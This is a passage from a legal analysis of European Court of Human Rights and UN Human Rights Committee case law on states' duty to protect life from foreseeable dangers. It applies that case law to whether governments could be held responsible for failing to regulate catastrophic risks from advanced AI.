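The part of the judgment on property suggests a fuller reason. The European Court of Human Rights noted there that the state regulates and controls waste treatment, which makes it responsible for accidents at a rubbish tip. A government can refuse to license a dangerous activity, attach conditions to the licence, shut the site down or make the operator pay for precautions. It has none of these options with a mountain, and has to pay for protection from the same budget as schools and roads. A government can therefore plead limited resources more credibly when the danger is natural.

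On this reasoning, a government would find it harder to argue that it lacked the resources to deal with advanced AI than with mudslides, because companies create the danger from AI and the state could require them to pay to reduce it. The government would still have the wide margin of appreciation that states have in difficult technical fields, which applies to both natural and man-made dangers.

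The distinction affected the result for the applicants' property. In *Öneryıldız* the Court had required the same measures to protect homes as to protect the people living in them. In *Budayeva* it held that natural disasters do not call for the same degree of state involvement, and it found no violation of the right to property. It also doubted causation, because it was unclear how far sound defences would have reduced the damage, and a warning could help residents escape but would not protect their homes.

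Natural and man-made dangers are hard to separate even at Tyrnauz. After the 1999 mudslide a geographer, I. Seinova, warned that an unstable dam above the town was itself a danger, because dam collapses elsewhere had made mudslides up to ten times more destructive. The mud that hit the flats on 19 July carried the remains of a dam the authorities had built. The Court nevertheless treated the whole event as a natural disaster. It might have been stricter with Russia if it had seen the dam as part of the danger.

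### A reservoir in a rainstorm

The European Court of Human Rights faced this problem directly in *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia* (2012). The case concerned a flood in Vladivostok on 7 August 2001, below the Pionerskoye reservoir, which supplied the city with drinking water. About a month's rain fell that day, far more than forecasters had predicted. To stop the dam from breaking, the state-owned company running the reservoir had increased the release of water from 12 cubic metres per second to 167 by noon. One applicant waded breast-deep through the flood with her 21-month-old son.

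The Court accepted that the rain was exceptional and that the company could not have avoided releasing the water, but it refused to treat the flood as a natural disaster. A reservoir holding millions of cubic metres of water is a man-made industrial facility, and operating one in an area of typhoons and heavy rain is a dangerous activity. Regardless of the weather, the authorities should have foreseen that the company might have to release water urgently and how that would affect the area below the dam. They had to assess all the risks of operating the reservoir and take practical steps to protect the people exposed to them.

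They had known about those risks for at least two years. In June 1999 the head of the water company warned the city that rubbish and trees were blocking the river channel, and that an urgent release could flood an area where more than 5,000 people lived. That September the city's emergency commission noted that officials raised the problem every year without doing anything about it. It ordered them to clear the channel and restore the early-warning system. Workers removed thirty old cars from the river, but an inspection in July 2001 found more car bodies, as well as bushes, trees and household waste. Even the commission's target was a channel that could carry only 30 to 40 cubic metres per second, about a tenth of what the reservoir's spillways could discharge.

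Construction below the dam had also continued. The reservoir's operating instructions prohibited development there without flood protection, but the authorities had never put that restriction into law, so prosecutors concluded that the new houses were legal.

The Court rejected Russia's resource argument, holding that it would not have been an impossible or disproportionate burden for the authorities to comply with "their own decisions" on the channel and the alarm. This time it also criticised them for doing nothing after the disaster. Together with *Budayeva*, this puts a government in an awkward position after a disaster, because acting suggests that it could have acted sooner, while doing nothing prolongs the breach.

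The applicants also won their property claim. The Court required the same measures to protect homes as to protect lives, as it had in *Öneryıldız*. The result differed from *Budayeva* partly because the Court called the flood an industrial accident, and partly because experts had found that the blocked channel contributed significantly to the height of the water.

| Case | What the authorities knew | Affordable measure | What they did | Outcome |
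|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Öneryıldız* (2004) | Experts had reported that methane at the tip could explode | A gas-extraction system | Contested the report and opposed closing the tip | Violations of the rights to life and property |
| *Budayeva* (2008) | The defences were in disrepair and another mudslide was likely that summer | Observation posts, for a grant of about €4,000 | Gave no warning until the mud arrived | Violation of the right to life, but not of the right to property |
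| *Kolyadenko* (2012) | An urgent release could flood an area with over 5,000 residents | Clearing the channel and restoring the alarm | Removed some debris but did not restore the alarm | Violations of the rights to life and property |

In each case an official body or court-appointed expert had identified the problem in writing, and the remedy was ordinary. The Court never had to choose between rival expert opinions about what would work, or estimate the cost of an untried precaution. These judgments are therefore a better guide to cases of neglect than to cases of technical disagreement.

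### Earthquakes and the buildings that fall down

Governments cannot prevent earthquakes. The European Court of Human Rights therefore held in *M. Özel and Others v. Turkey* (2015) that prevention, for earthquakes, means reducing their effects, mainly through land-use planning and building control.

The case arose from the earthquake of 17 August 1999 in north-western Turkey, which killed more than 17,000 people. In the town of Çınarcık, 195 people died when buildings on two estates collapsed. Developers had put up blocks of flats taller than their permits allowed, and the municipal council had responded by raising the legal height to six storeys. In 1995 the council's head of technical services told councillors that applications for extra storeys did not meet the legal conditions, but they approved several anyway. The housing ministry repeatedly told the municipality to take action, without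 result. After the earthquake, investigators found mussel shells in the concrete because the builders had used sea sand. Concrete samples from one collapsed building had half the strength they should have had.

The Court observed that the authorities knew about the earthquake risk and that local officials appeared to have failed to inspect the buildings. But it rejected this part of the case as out of time, because the families had complained more than six months after the final domestic decision. It found a violation only in the criminal proceedings, which had lasted almost twelve years and ended in the conviction of two of the five defendants. The Court's remarks on prevention are useful guidance, but it did not decide whether Turkey had breached its duty to prevent such deaths.

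*Erdal Muhammet Arslan and Others v. Türkiye* (2023) described the duty more fully. It concerned the Bayram Hotel in the eastern city of Van, which survived a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in October 2011 but collapsed in a weaker one on 9 November. Twenty-four people staying there died, according to another family's application to the Turkish Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights gave local authorities the main responsibility for prevention, including compliance with the rules on earthquake-resistant construction. It said national authorities must supervise and inspect existing buildings, and states should also inform the public about the danger and prepare rescue plans. These are obligations of means, so a state can meet them even if buildings collapse and people die.

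The Court unanimously found no violation, as Turkish Minute's *ECtHR rules no violation of right to life in 2011 Turkey earthquake* reported. The relatives had already received compensation through the administrative courts and wanted criminal proceedings against officials. According to the Court's registry, Turkey had provided an effective remedy and an appropriate judicial response. So the earthquake judgments describe a demanding duty of prevention, but neither found that a state had breached it.

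ECHR Blog's *Earthquakes in Türkiye and the Right to Life* (2023), a commentary on the much larger earthquakes of that year, argued that prosecuting building contractors would not be enough to satisfy the Convention, because Turkey also had to issue proper permits and enforce its construction rules beforehand. This is a sound reading of *M. Özel*. The state cannot control an earthquake, but it licenses and inspects buildings, and most of the Court's requirements concern those buildings.

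### Stricter review of delay

The European Court of Human Rights has kept the rule against disproportionate burdens in its more recent judgments, but has looked more closely at how seriously governments respond. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the case about toxic waste in Campania, it measured Italy's diligence against the seriousness of the threat and treated the timing of the response as of "primordial importance". Unlike the authorities at Tyrnauz, Italy had taken some measures, but it still lost. Taking some measures is therefore not enough if they are too slow and poorly coordinated for the danger.

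*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Swiss climate case of 2024, narrowed the margin in another way. Because climate change is so serious and there is general consensus on the need to limit it, the Grand Chamber gave states less freedom over whether to commit to adequate targets, but left them a wide margin over how to meet those targets. It made this distinction under the right to private and family life, having decided not to rule separately on the right to life. The distinction would still be useful to someone complaining that a government had set no safety objectives for advanced AI at all, but much less useful to someone who objected that the government had chosen licensing over mandatory audits.

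## General Comment 36 and foreseeable threats to life

The European Court of Human Rights usually asks whether a risk to life was real and immediate. The Human Rights Committee sets a lower threshold under the Covenant. In General Comment 36, which it adopted in 2018 to replace two comments from the 1980s, it wrote that states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, and it did not require those threats to be imminent. That wording is more favorable to someone complaining about advanced AI, whose worst dangers may be years away, but the Committee has applied it cautiously to harm expected in ten years or more.

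### What the comment asks of states

Under the basic rule in paragraph 7, states must exercise due diligence to protect people's lives from private persons and organisations. This duty extends to reasonably foreseeable threats. A state can breach it even if nobody dies, so a complainant does not have to wait until a disaster has happened.

Under paragraph 18, states must also adopt "any appropriate laws or other measures" to protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private actors. Paragraph 21 limits this duty to reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens, much as the European Court does. It also requires states to continuously supervise private entities such as transport companies, hospitals and security firms. These are only examples, so a government could not exclude AI developers merely because the Committee had not named them.

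Other paragraphs deal with particular dangers, and the Committee wrote "must" in some and "should" in others.

| Paragraph | Verb | What it asks of states |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | should | Ensure strict independent testing of "less-lethal" weapons such as Tasers |
| 16 | must | Regulate by law activities that may cause death, such as giving people new drugs, with effective institutional safeguards |
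| 26 | should | Address general conditions such as pervasive industrial accidents, and plan where necessary for disasters, including radioactive accidents and massive cyberattacks |
| 62 | should | Assess environmental impacts and pay "due regard" to the precautionary approach |
| 65 | must | Always consider how new weapons would affect the right to life |
| 65 | should | Not develop and put into operation autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use would be lawful |
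| 66 | must | Stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to non-state actors, and protect people against their accidental use |

The Committee did not explain the difference between "should" and "must", but its members paid attention to it. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3321st meeting* (2016), member Anja Seibert-Fohr asked to replace "should" with "shall" in the draft of what is now paragraph 22, on threats from foreign states and companies. Yuval Shany, one of the two members responsible for the draft, agreed, and the final text has "must". A government can therefore argue that the Committee was giving advice where it left "should".

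That weakens paragraph 26, which otherwise looks useful. The Committee cited *Öneryıldız* there for industrial accidents, and a massive cyberattack is one way people might misuse advanced AI. But for cyberattacks the Committee asks only for contingency and disaster-management plans. A government could comply by preparing hospitals to work without computers, without regulating any AI company. Paragraphs 18 and 21 would be a stronger basis for a complaint because they state obligations. The precautionary wording in paragraph 62 is limited because it is advice and concerns the environment.

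Paragraph 65, on autonomous weapons, is the closest the comment comes to AI. It says these weapons should not be "developed and put into operation" until it is clear that using them would be lawful, whereas elsewhere in the comment someone has to identify a foreseeable threat before the state must act. An advocate could try to extend this approach to general-purpose AI that might escape human control. But the Committee was writing about weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" and about who would be legally responsible for using them, and most AI models are not designed to kill anyone. The phrase "developed and put into operation" also leaves room to argue that development alone is acceptable.

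Paragraph 66 may be more useful for at least one kind of catastrophe. If an AI model could give a terrorist group substantial help in making a biological weapon, a complainant could argue that controlling access to the model was one of the "necessary measures" against proliferation. The complainant would not have to show that AI development is itself a dangerous activity. But the measures must be "in accordance with" states' international obligations, so a government could reply that the paragraph adds nothing to the existing weapons treaties.

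### What the drafters disputed

The Committee took more than three years to complete the comment and invited governments, academics and civil society groups to take part, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life*. Committee members disagreed about how far the duty should extend.

In October 2016, the draft of paragraph 18 still required states to protect life from all "possible" threats. Seibert-Fohr proposed "foreseeable" instead, in line with the International Court of Justice's case law on genocide, and the UN Human Rights Committee provisionally adopted the paragraph subject to changes on that basis. The final comment uses "reasonably foreseeable". The change matters for AI because almost any disaster is possible, but under the new wording a complainant needs some basis for expecting the threat, beyond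 being able to describe it.

The members also considered requiring immediacy. For activities that affect people abroad, Seibert-Fohr suggested covering only those with "a real and immediate impact" on the right to life, an expression she said was common in discussions of due diligence. Olivier de Frouville thought this too restrictive, because environmental effects might take a long time to become apparent. Politi thought even a potential impact should require due diligence, and mentioned nuclear power plants. Seibert-Fohr answered that states could not be expected to regulate everything that might have some far-reaching effect. The final text uses neither "immediate" nor "potential", so the Committee left out immediacy deliberately, at least for activities that affect people abroad.

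The draft of what became paragraph 21 excused states from "impossible or disproportionate burdens", wording that came from an Inter-American Court judgment on an indigenous community in Paraguay. De Frouville also complained that this was far less rigorous than the standard elsewhere in the draft. The Committee later dropped "impossible" but kept "disproportionate", which probably changes little, since an impossible burden would be disproportionate anyway.

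In the discussion of cross-border environmental harm, Shany pointed to the lack of case law and cautioned his colleagues against overstepping their mandate.

After the members finished a first reading in July 2017, Shany said that they were "not yet halfway" to a final version, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3401st meeting* (2017). By the autumn, the Committee had received comments from states and begun a second reading, as UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee resumes discussion draft general comment* (2017) reported. The published record of the final stage is incomplete. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018), from a week before adoption, notes that the Committee issued no records for the previous three meetings.

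Governments sometimes question the authority of such comments. Responding to the draft of the preceding general comment, on liberty and security, the United States (2015) urged the Committee to avoid categorical statements about states' obligations unless it grounded them in the Covenant's text or another source of treaty interpretation. In the United States' view, the Committee's own earlier observations were not enough. The same criticism applies to parts of General Comment 36, because many of its footnotes cite the Committee's previous findings about particular countries. The criticism is weaker for paragraphs 18 and 21, where the Committee derived the duty to protect life from the Covenant's words.

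### Pesticides in Paraguay

The UN Human Rights Committee has applied its threshold to a case much like the European Court's industrial ones. Its *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2019) on *Portillo Cáceres v. Paraguay* concern Colonia Yerutí, a farming settlement of about 400 people surrounded by industrial soybean farms. Paraguayan law required a 100-metre buffer zone between homes and fields where farmers used pesticides, but according to the families who complained, the farms planted soybeans right up to their houses. The residents protested to the authorities every planting season and never received a reply.

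In January 2011 Rubén Portillo Cáceres, a 26-year-old farmer, fell ill with vomiting and fever and died on the way to a hospital more than four hours away. Twenty-two other residents went to hospital with similar symptoms over the next few days. Officials found banned agrochemicals in the family's well. Neither of the two neighbouring producers they inspected had an environmental permit or a buffer zone.

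Paraguay argued that nobody had proved poisoning, because blood and urine tests on the survivors were normal. It added that a failure of supervision was unlikely, since the country had environmental laws and agencies to enforce them. But in April 2011 one of its own courts had held that the agricultural regulator was not supervising pesticide use and that the environment ministry had allowed serious harm to residents. The ministry had admitted it was short of money and staff. The families said that nobody carried out the court's order and that the spraying continued.

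The Committee found that Paraguay had violated the rights to life, to private and family life and to an effective remedy because it had not adequately enforced its environmental rules, according to ESCR-Net's *Portillo Caceres and others v Paraguay* (2020). The Committee called the heavy pesticide spraying "a reasonably foreseeable threat to the victims' lives", as quoted in Global Agriculture's *Paraguay blamed for human rights violations related to pesticide spraying*. Prosecutors had requested an autopsy four times without getting one, but the claim succeeded without proof of what killed Portillo Cáceres.

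According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Human Rights and the Environment*, this was the first time the Committee had ruled on a state's duty to protect people from environmental degradation, and the decision followed the lead of regional human rights bodies. Le Moli (2020) calls it a landmark for connecting environmental protection with the right to a life with dignity. The decision is less significant on foreseeability. As at the Istanbul rubbish tip, the state had a suitable rule but did not enforce it despite warnings. The danger had been making people ill for years by the time the Committee heard the case, so the same facts might well have satisfied the European Court's stricter test.

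### Rising seas in Kiribati

In *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, the UN Human Rights Committee (2020) considered a danger that lay mostly in the future. New Zealand had deported Ioane Teitiota to Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific country, in September 2015. He argued that the rising sea was contaminating fresh water, ruining crops and causing violent disputes over the remaining land, and that Kiribati would become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years.

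The Committee found no violation. It accepted that sea level rise was likely to make Kiribati uninhabitable, but reasoned that a timeframe of 10 to 15 years "could allow for intervening acts by the Republic of Kiribati", which might protect or relocate its people with international help.

The decision is a weaker precedent on distant threats than it first appears. In deportation cases, the risk must be personal to the complainant, except in the most extreme circumstances. The Committee also defers to national authorities unless their assessment was clearly arbitrary, manifestly wrong or a denial of justice. A New Zealand tribunal had accepted all of Teitiota's evidence but thought the risk to his life was "firmly in the realm of conjecture or surmise". The Committee therefore had to decide only whether New Zealand had assessed the evidence acceptably, not whether any government had done enough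 about rising seas.

The Committee also said, in a remark that helps complainants, that because the submersion of an entire country is such an extreme risk, living conditions there might become incompatible with the right to life with dignity before it happens. Someone worried about AI could cite this to argue that governments must respond earlier to larger dangers. The analogy is imperfect because the Committee was describing conditions that get steadily worse as the water rises, and an AI catastrophe might come with no such decline beforehand.

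Two members dissented. Duncan Laki Muhumuza thought it "counterintuitive to the protection of life" to wait until deaths were frequent, and compared the deportation to forcing a drowning person back onto a sinking vessel. Vasilka Sancin argued that the burden was on New Zealand to prove that the family would have safe drinking water.

### Rising seas in the Torres Strait

*Billy v. Australia* raised the question more directly, because the complainants lived in the country they accused. Eight people from four low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, acting also for six of their children, argued that Australia had failed to cut its emissions or protect their islands. In July 2022, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated their rights to family life and minority culture, but not their right to life (*Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)*, 2023). According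 to Gavouneli's *Introductory Note to Views Adopted by the Committee Under Art. 5(4)*, this was the first time the Committee had found a state in breach of the Covenant for failing to act on climate change.

Australia challenged General Comment 36, arguing that neither the ordinary meaning of Article 6 nor the rules of treaty interpretation supported a right to life with dignity. It also said that a state's positive obligations were limited principally to threats from private parties within its jurisdiction and control, though they might extend to direct and specific environmental dangers such as pesticides. In reply, the Committee cited the Covenant's preamble, which bases human rights on inherent dignity and refers to freedom from fear and want. It held that threats to life could include the effects of climate change.

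Australia developed its narrower reading for a problem with millions of causes around the world. That reading would be less useful to a government with a major AI developer on its own territory, because that government could license or restrict the company.

The majority held that the islanders had not shown that, at that time, they had suffered harm to their own health or faced "a real and reasonably foreseeable risk" of physical danger or extreme hardship that could threaten their lives. The islanders also claimed that two of the islands would be uninhabitable in 10 years and the other two in 10 to 15. Following its reasoning in *Teitiota*, the majority replied that this period could allow for "intervening acts by the State party" to protect or relocate them. It noted that Australia had finished a 1,022-metre sea wall on one island and planned to complete works on the other three by 2023,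 and said it was "not in a position to conclude" that these measures would be insufficient.

This reasoning fits *Teitiota* better than *Billy*. In *Teitiota*, New Zealand was the accused state and the intervening acts would have come from Kiribati, whereas in *Billy*, Australia was both the accused state and the one expected to intervene. A government may have done too little so far even if it still has time to do its duty. If time alone were a defence, a state could not breach the duty until it was nearly too late to prevent the harm.

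On a narrower reading, which avoids this problem, Australia was not in breach because it was already building sea walls and the Committee could not say that they would fail. A state that had ten years' warning and no programme could then still be in breach. The majority did not say whether the time left or the work under way was decisive, so a future complainant could argue for the narrower reading but not rely on it.

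In its reasoning on culture, the Committee held that Australia could reasonably have foreseen the threat, since members of the community had been raising it since the 1990s. Foreseeability was therefore not the main obstacle to the right-to-life claim. The Committee found that the delay in building the walls had violated the islanders' rights to culture and to family life and home, but not their right to life. Carlos Gómez Martínez, who would have found no violation of any right, asked how his colleagues could judge the measures inadequate for the other rights but be unable to do so for the right to life. One possible answer is that the sea had already flooded villages and damaged burial grounds, whereas the majority was not persuaded that it had yet endangered anyone's life.

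Five of the eighteen members who took part would have found a violation of the right to life. Three of them, Arif Bulkan, Marcia Kran and Vasilka Sancin, wrote a joint opinion arguing that the majority had used the wrong threshold. They said it had borrowed the "real and foreseeable risk" test from refugee cases, when it should have asked, as in *Portillo Cáceres*, whether there was "a reasonably foreseeable threat". They considered the flooding, the loss of food sources and evidence that the islands would be uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years enough to show such a threat. They also pointed to a 2014 report in which a government agency found that Australia had taken no steps on 33 of 34 suggested adaptation measures.

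The joint opinion is closer to the wording of General Comment 36, whose paragraphs on the duty to protect life do not require the threat to be "real" as well as foreseeable. But it is stricter than the comment about precaution. It says that states "must" duly consider the precautionary approach to climate change, whereas paragraph 62 says only that they "should". The other thirteen members did not join the opinion, and for now a complainant would have to meet the majority's more demanding test.

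Another member, Gentian Zyberi, agreed with the majority's result but argued that the due diligence required of each state should depend on the size of the risk and the state's capacity to address it. He would hold wealthy countries and large emitters to a higher standard. By the same logic, the few countries where companies train frontier AI would have a stricter duty than countries that only import it.

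### The same danger before the Court and the Committee

The chlorine plant beside a primary school shows how the two thresholds differ. Suppose engineers report that its tanks are safe today but that the steel will probably fail in about twelve years unless the company replaces it.

Before the European Court, the parents could rely on the framework duty if the country had no rules or inspections for ageing tanks. To get the authorities to take specific steps at this plant, they would have to show a real and immediate risk. The government would reply that twelve years is not immediate. The parents might answer that the school is only two hundred metres away, but they could easily lose that argument while the tanks were still sound.

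Under the general comment, they could skip it before the Human Rights Committee. The failure is reasonably foreseeable from the day officials receive the report, and the dispute would be about what the state had done since. If the state had ordered the company to replace the tanks within eight years and was checking progress, *Billy* suggests the complaint would fail. If officials had ignored the report for a decade, little time would remain for intervening acts, and the Committee would have no programme to defer to.

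The engineers in this example agree about the steel, but the Committee has not yet had to apply its threshold to a danger that large and distant when experts disagree about whether it exists. In *Teitiota* it accepted that rising seas would probably make Kiribati uninhabitable, and in *Billy* the islanders said that Australia had not challenged their account of the science.

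## How real, how near and how well known the danger must be

The European Court of Human Rights asks for a "real and immediate" risk, so parents who learn that chlorine tanks will probably fail in twelve years could lose their case. The Court introduced that test in *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about one violent man and one family. It has since applied versions of the test to a rubbish tip, a reservoir and the pollution of an area with almost three million residents. What a complainant has to prove has changed a good deal since *Osman*, although the test is worded in almost the same way.

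### A test made for the police

In the 1980s a London schoolteacher became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The police heard about worrying incidents but did not arrest the teacher in time. He shot and wounded Ahmet and killed Ahmet's father, and the family complained that the police should have protected them.

Under the *Osman* test, a state breaches its operational duty if the authorities knew, or should have known at the time, that someone else's crimes posed a "real and immediate risk" to the life of one or more identified people, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid that risk.

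The Court rejected the British government's narrower rule, under which only gross negligence or wilful disregard of the duty to protect life would count as a violation. Stoyanova (2020), in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, points out that this rule would have required states to act in considerably fewer situations. The Osmans still lost, because they could not point to a time when the police knew or ought to have known that the teacher was about to endanger their lives. A complainant therefore has to show what officials knew or should have known, and when, without having to prove that they were grossly negligent or wilfully disregarded their duty.

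### From one family to a whole population

Stoyanova explains that only the operational duty, under which the police might guard a named family, depends on knowing of a risk to people "identifiable in advance". The Court assumes that the framework duty applies all the time. A ministry writing rules for rubbish tips does not know who will live beside them, so it would make little sense to require it to identify the victims in advance.

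In practice the Court has also loosened the operational duty for dangerous activities. In the Istanbul rubbish tip case, it was enough that the authorities should have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living nearby, without proof that any official knew of the Öneryıldız family in particular. When a hazard has a fixed location, the duty covers people within its reach, even if the authorities had not identified them individually.

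Article 2 can apply even if nobody dies, provided that the risk to life was real and imminent. In *Makaratzis v. Greece* (2004), the Court applied it to a driver who survived police gunfire, and in *Kolyadenko* to residents who escaped the flood below the Vladivostok reservoir.

This rule helps complainants, but it also means that the Court uses the threshold to decide both when the authorities must take specific protective steps and whether a living person can rely on Article 2 at all, apparently even in a complaint about missing laws. So although a state owes the framework duty at all times, healthy people may be unable to enforce it under Article 2 until the danger is real and imminent. Bereaved families do not face that obstacle. But anyone who complained about catastrophic AI risk before a catastrophe would be a living complainant, and so would have to meet the threshold even if their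 only grievance was that their government had passed no law.

### What a government ought to know

Under international law, a state can generally be responsible for a wrong without being at fault. The test is whether it did what its obligation required. But some obligations are breached only if the state was at fault, and this is often true of duties to prevent harm. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did not warn other states.

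To be held responsible under the European Convention, a state must have actually known of the danger or been negligent. Stoyanova observes that a state, being an organisation, has no mind, so judges compare its conduct with that of a diligent state. Judges still consider what particular officials knew. In *Nencheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2013), where severely disabled children died in an institution during the winter, the Court noted that the institution's director and the city's mayor had told senior officials at the social ministry about the dire conditions.

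Stoyanova mainly argues that whether a state "ought to have known" of a danger depends on what is fair to expect of it as well as on the facts. Judges are influenced by how heavy a burden they would place on the state and by how closely its omission is connected to the harm. This seems right. A ministry can easily ask a company for its safety-test results, for example, so a court would readily hold that the ministry should have known what they contained. The court would be much slower to blame the ministry for missing a flaw that no laboratory had found.

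In *L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a woman whose father had served at the British nuclear tests on Christmas Island argued that officials should have warned her parents and monitored her health. Radiation was already known to be dangerous, but her case depended on a more specific danger, that a man's exposure could give leukaemia to a child he later fathered. The Court held that Britain had to act on its own initiative only if it had appeared likely at the time that the father's exposure might create a real risk to her health. The information available then did not show that, so the Court found no breach.

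The Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014), the asbestos case. Scientists had been publishing research on the dangers of asbestos for decades while men worked with it at the Maltese shipyard. The Court held that the government knew or ought to have known about those dangers from at least the early 1970s, so it did not matter whether a particular official in Malta had read the research.

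The contrast suggests that knowing an activity is dangerous is not the same as knowing every way it can kill. Malta had access to evidence that breathing asbestos dust caused fatal disease, which is how the worker died. Britain had evidence about radiation, but not about the route by which it supposedly reached L.C.B. A complainant worried about AI would therefore do better to cite published research on a particular route to mass death, such as help in making a pathogen, than general statements that the technology could be catastrophic.

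The standard for available knowledge is also objective. Stoyanova compares it to the International Law Commission's work on hazardous activities that cause damage across borders, whose commentary defines risk by what "a properly informed observer" understood or ought to have understood. Under that test, a government could not use its own lack of technical staff as an excuse. The test does not settle what happens when properly informed observers disagree, as they usually do about advanced AI.

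### How likely is "real"?

The European Court of Human Rights has never set a minimum probability of harm. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), it repeated that a general rule on what counts as real and imminent may be impossible because so much depends on the circumstances. But it defined a "real" risk as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life. "Ascertainable" concerns the quality of the evidence more than the probability of harm. Under this definition, a fairly small risk that engineers can measure might qualify more easily than a larger one they can only guess at.

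British judges have said more about how small a risk can be. The UK Supreme Court's *Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust* (2012) concerned Melanie Rabone, a 24-year-old who had suffered from depression since 2000 and entered a psychiatric unit as a voluntary patient on 11 April 2005. On 19 April the unit let her go home on leave, and she hanged herself the next day, according to *Rabone and four unresolved problems in mental health law*.

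JUSTICE's *Rabone & Anor v Pennine Care NHS Foundation*, a summary by a British law reform charity, lists the few well-defined situations in which British courts had by then accepted the operational duty. These included cases involving prisoners at risk of suicide, people threatened by criminals and psychiatric patients detained in hospital. The Supreme Court extended the duty to voluntary psychiatric patients. It also treated a risk of death as real if it was "more than remote or fanciful", as the law firm Bevan Brittan (2012) reported, so the chance of death can be well below 50%.

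That is encouraging for anyone complaining about an unlikely disaster, but *Rabone* is a British decision and does not bind the Strasbourg judges. The case also concerned a single patient in a hospital's care, and the hospital could take the obvious precaution of refusing the leave. A low threshold is easier to accept when acting on it requires so little.

Applying the test to a population raises a further problem that did not arise in *Rabone*. Suppose pollution gives each of 2.9 million residents a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal cancer. Each person will probably be fine, but about 2,900 will die, and the authorities can be practically certain that some will. Now suppose there is instead a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills everyone. Each resident's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same, but almost certainly nobody will die.

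Catastrophic AI risk resembles the accident. The methane at the Istanbul tip was also a danger that could kill many people at once, but experts had warned that nothing at the site could prevent an explosion, so the judges did not have to decide how small a chance would be enough. If "more than remote or fanciful" is the right test, the size of the possible loss does not need to be considered. If the test is stricter, a complainant would have to argue that the number of lives at stake, as well as the probability, can make a threat "serious". The Court's definition does not exclude that argument, but the Court has not adopted it.

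### How soon is "imminent"?

The Court used the word "immediate" in *Osman* and uses "imminent" in its recent environmental judgments, but neither word refers to a fixed period. The British judges in *Rabone* took "immediate" to mean present and continuing, so a risk that existed now could qualify even if nobody could say when it would lead to a death. Under this broad reading, a tank that might burst at any time in the next ten years would pose an immediate risk, but the chlorine tanks in the earlier example would not while their steel was sound.

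The European Court looks at whether the danger was close in both space and time. Wadud (2024), a lecturer in human rights law, notes that in *Kolyadenko* imminence depended on whether the applicants were at home when the floodwater came in. That test works for a flood but is of little use for harm that builds up over decades.

The Grand Chamber dealt with slow harm in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen*, the 2024 climate case against Switzerland. The applicants were four older women and an association of more than 2,000 members with an average age of 73. They relied on evidence that heatwaves kill people, particularly older women. The UN's climate panel had found with high confidence that older adults were among those at highest risk, and other studies attributed tens of thousands of premature deaths in Europe since 2000 to heatwaves.

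In paragraphs 507 to 513 of the judgment, the Court accepted that failing to combat climate change was like failing to control an activity that by its nature can put lives at risk. But it held that the right to life could not protect the population in the abstract from every possible harm arising from climate change, so the risk still had to be "real and imminent". It then adjusted the meaning of that phrase for climate cases. There was a grave risk that the effects of climate change would become inevitable and irreversible, and they were likely to grow more frequent and more serious. For those reasons, the Court said, the test "may be understood as" requiring a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat with "an element of material and temporal proximity".

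The Court set out this test but did not apply it, so it did not decide whether the association's complaint succeeded under the right to life. It said it was "more questionable" whether Switzerland's shortcomings had consequences so life-threatening that Article 2 applied, and decided the association's case under the right to private and family life. It rejected the four women's own complaints because the women did not meet the requirements for individual victims in climate cases.

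Wadud argues that in this passage the Court replaced the old threshold with a liberal standard of foreseeable risk. In her view, the Court went further than the Human Rights Committee's majority in *Billy v. Australia* and sided with the members who would have found a violation of the right to life there. Judge Eicke, who dissented in the Swiss case, also thought the Court's approach was new. According to Wadud, he called it questionable and considered the effects of climate change too remote to engage Article 2.

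Both probably overstate its significance. The Court kept the word "temporal", which a standard of pure foreseeability would not need. A more modest reading is that if a harm cannot be undone or stopped past a certain point, the danger can count as close when that point is close, even though most of the deaths would come later. A complainant could make the same argument about losing control of an AI system, since the last chance to prevent the deaths might come well before the first of them. The government would answer that the Court adjusted the test expressly for "the climate-change context", in which people were already dying from heat and no state in the case disputed the science.

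### Campania's buried waste

Nine months later, a Chamber of seven judges found a violation of the right to life in a case of slow harm, *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (30 January 2025). The case concerned the illegal dumping, burying and burning of waste in ninety municipalities around Naples and Caserta, with about 2.9 million residents. *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* (Heri, 2025) describes it as the first pollution case in which the Court found a violation of the right to life.

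The waste included industrial sludge, solvents and ash. Criminal groups brought much of it from northern Italy and buried it in quarries or in pits on farmland, where people kept growing crops. Some of it went into compost. Businesses and residents also dumped waste illegally, and fires released dioxins, which cause cancer. The evidence in the European Court of Human Rights' judgment shows that Italian officials had known about this for a long time.

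| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1988 | The authorities knew about the illegal dumping and burying of hazardous waste by this year at the latest, a parliamentary commission later found |
| 1996 | The same commission reported that cancer death rates had doubled in 35 municipalities, many of them in the affected area |
| 1997 | A member of one of the criminal groups told parliament about systematic burials, and the state kept the testimony secret until 2013 |
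| 1998 | A second commission urged research into whether the waste was causing the cancers |
| 2000–2002 | The regional environment agency found about 980 illegal tips |
| 2004 | Two published studies reported rising cancer mortality in affected areas |
| 2011 | The US Navy issued precautions to its personnel living there, and noted how little information Italy had |
| December 2013 | Italy adopted its first general measure to establish the extent of the pollution |

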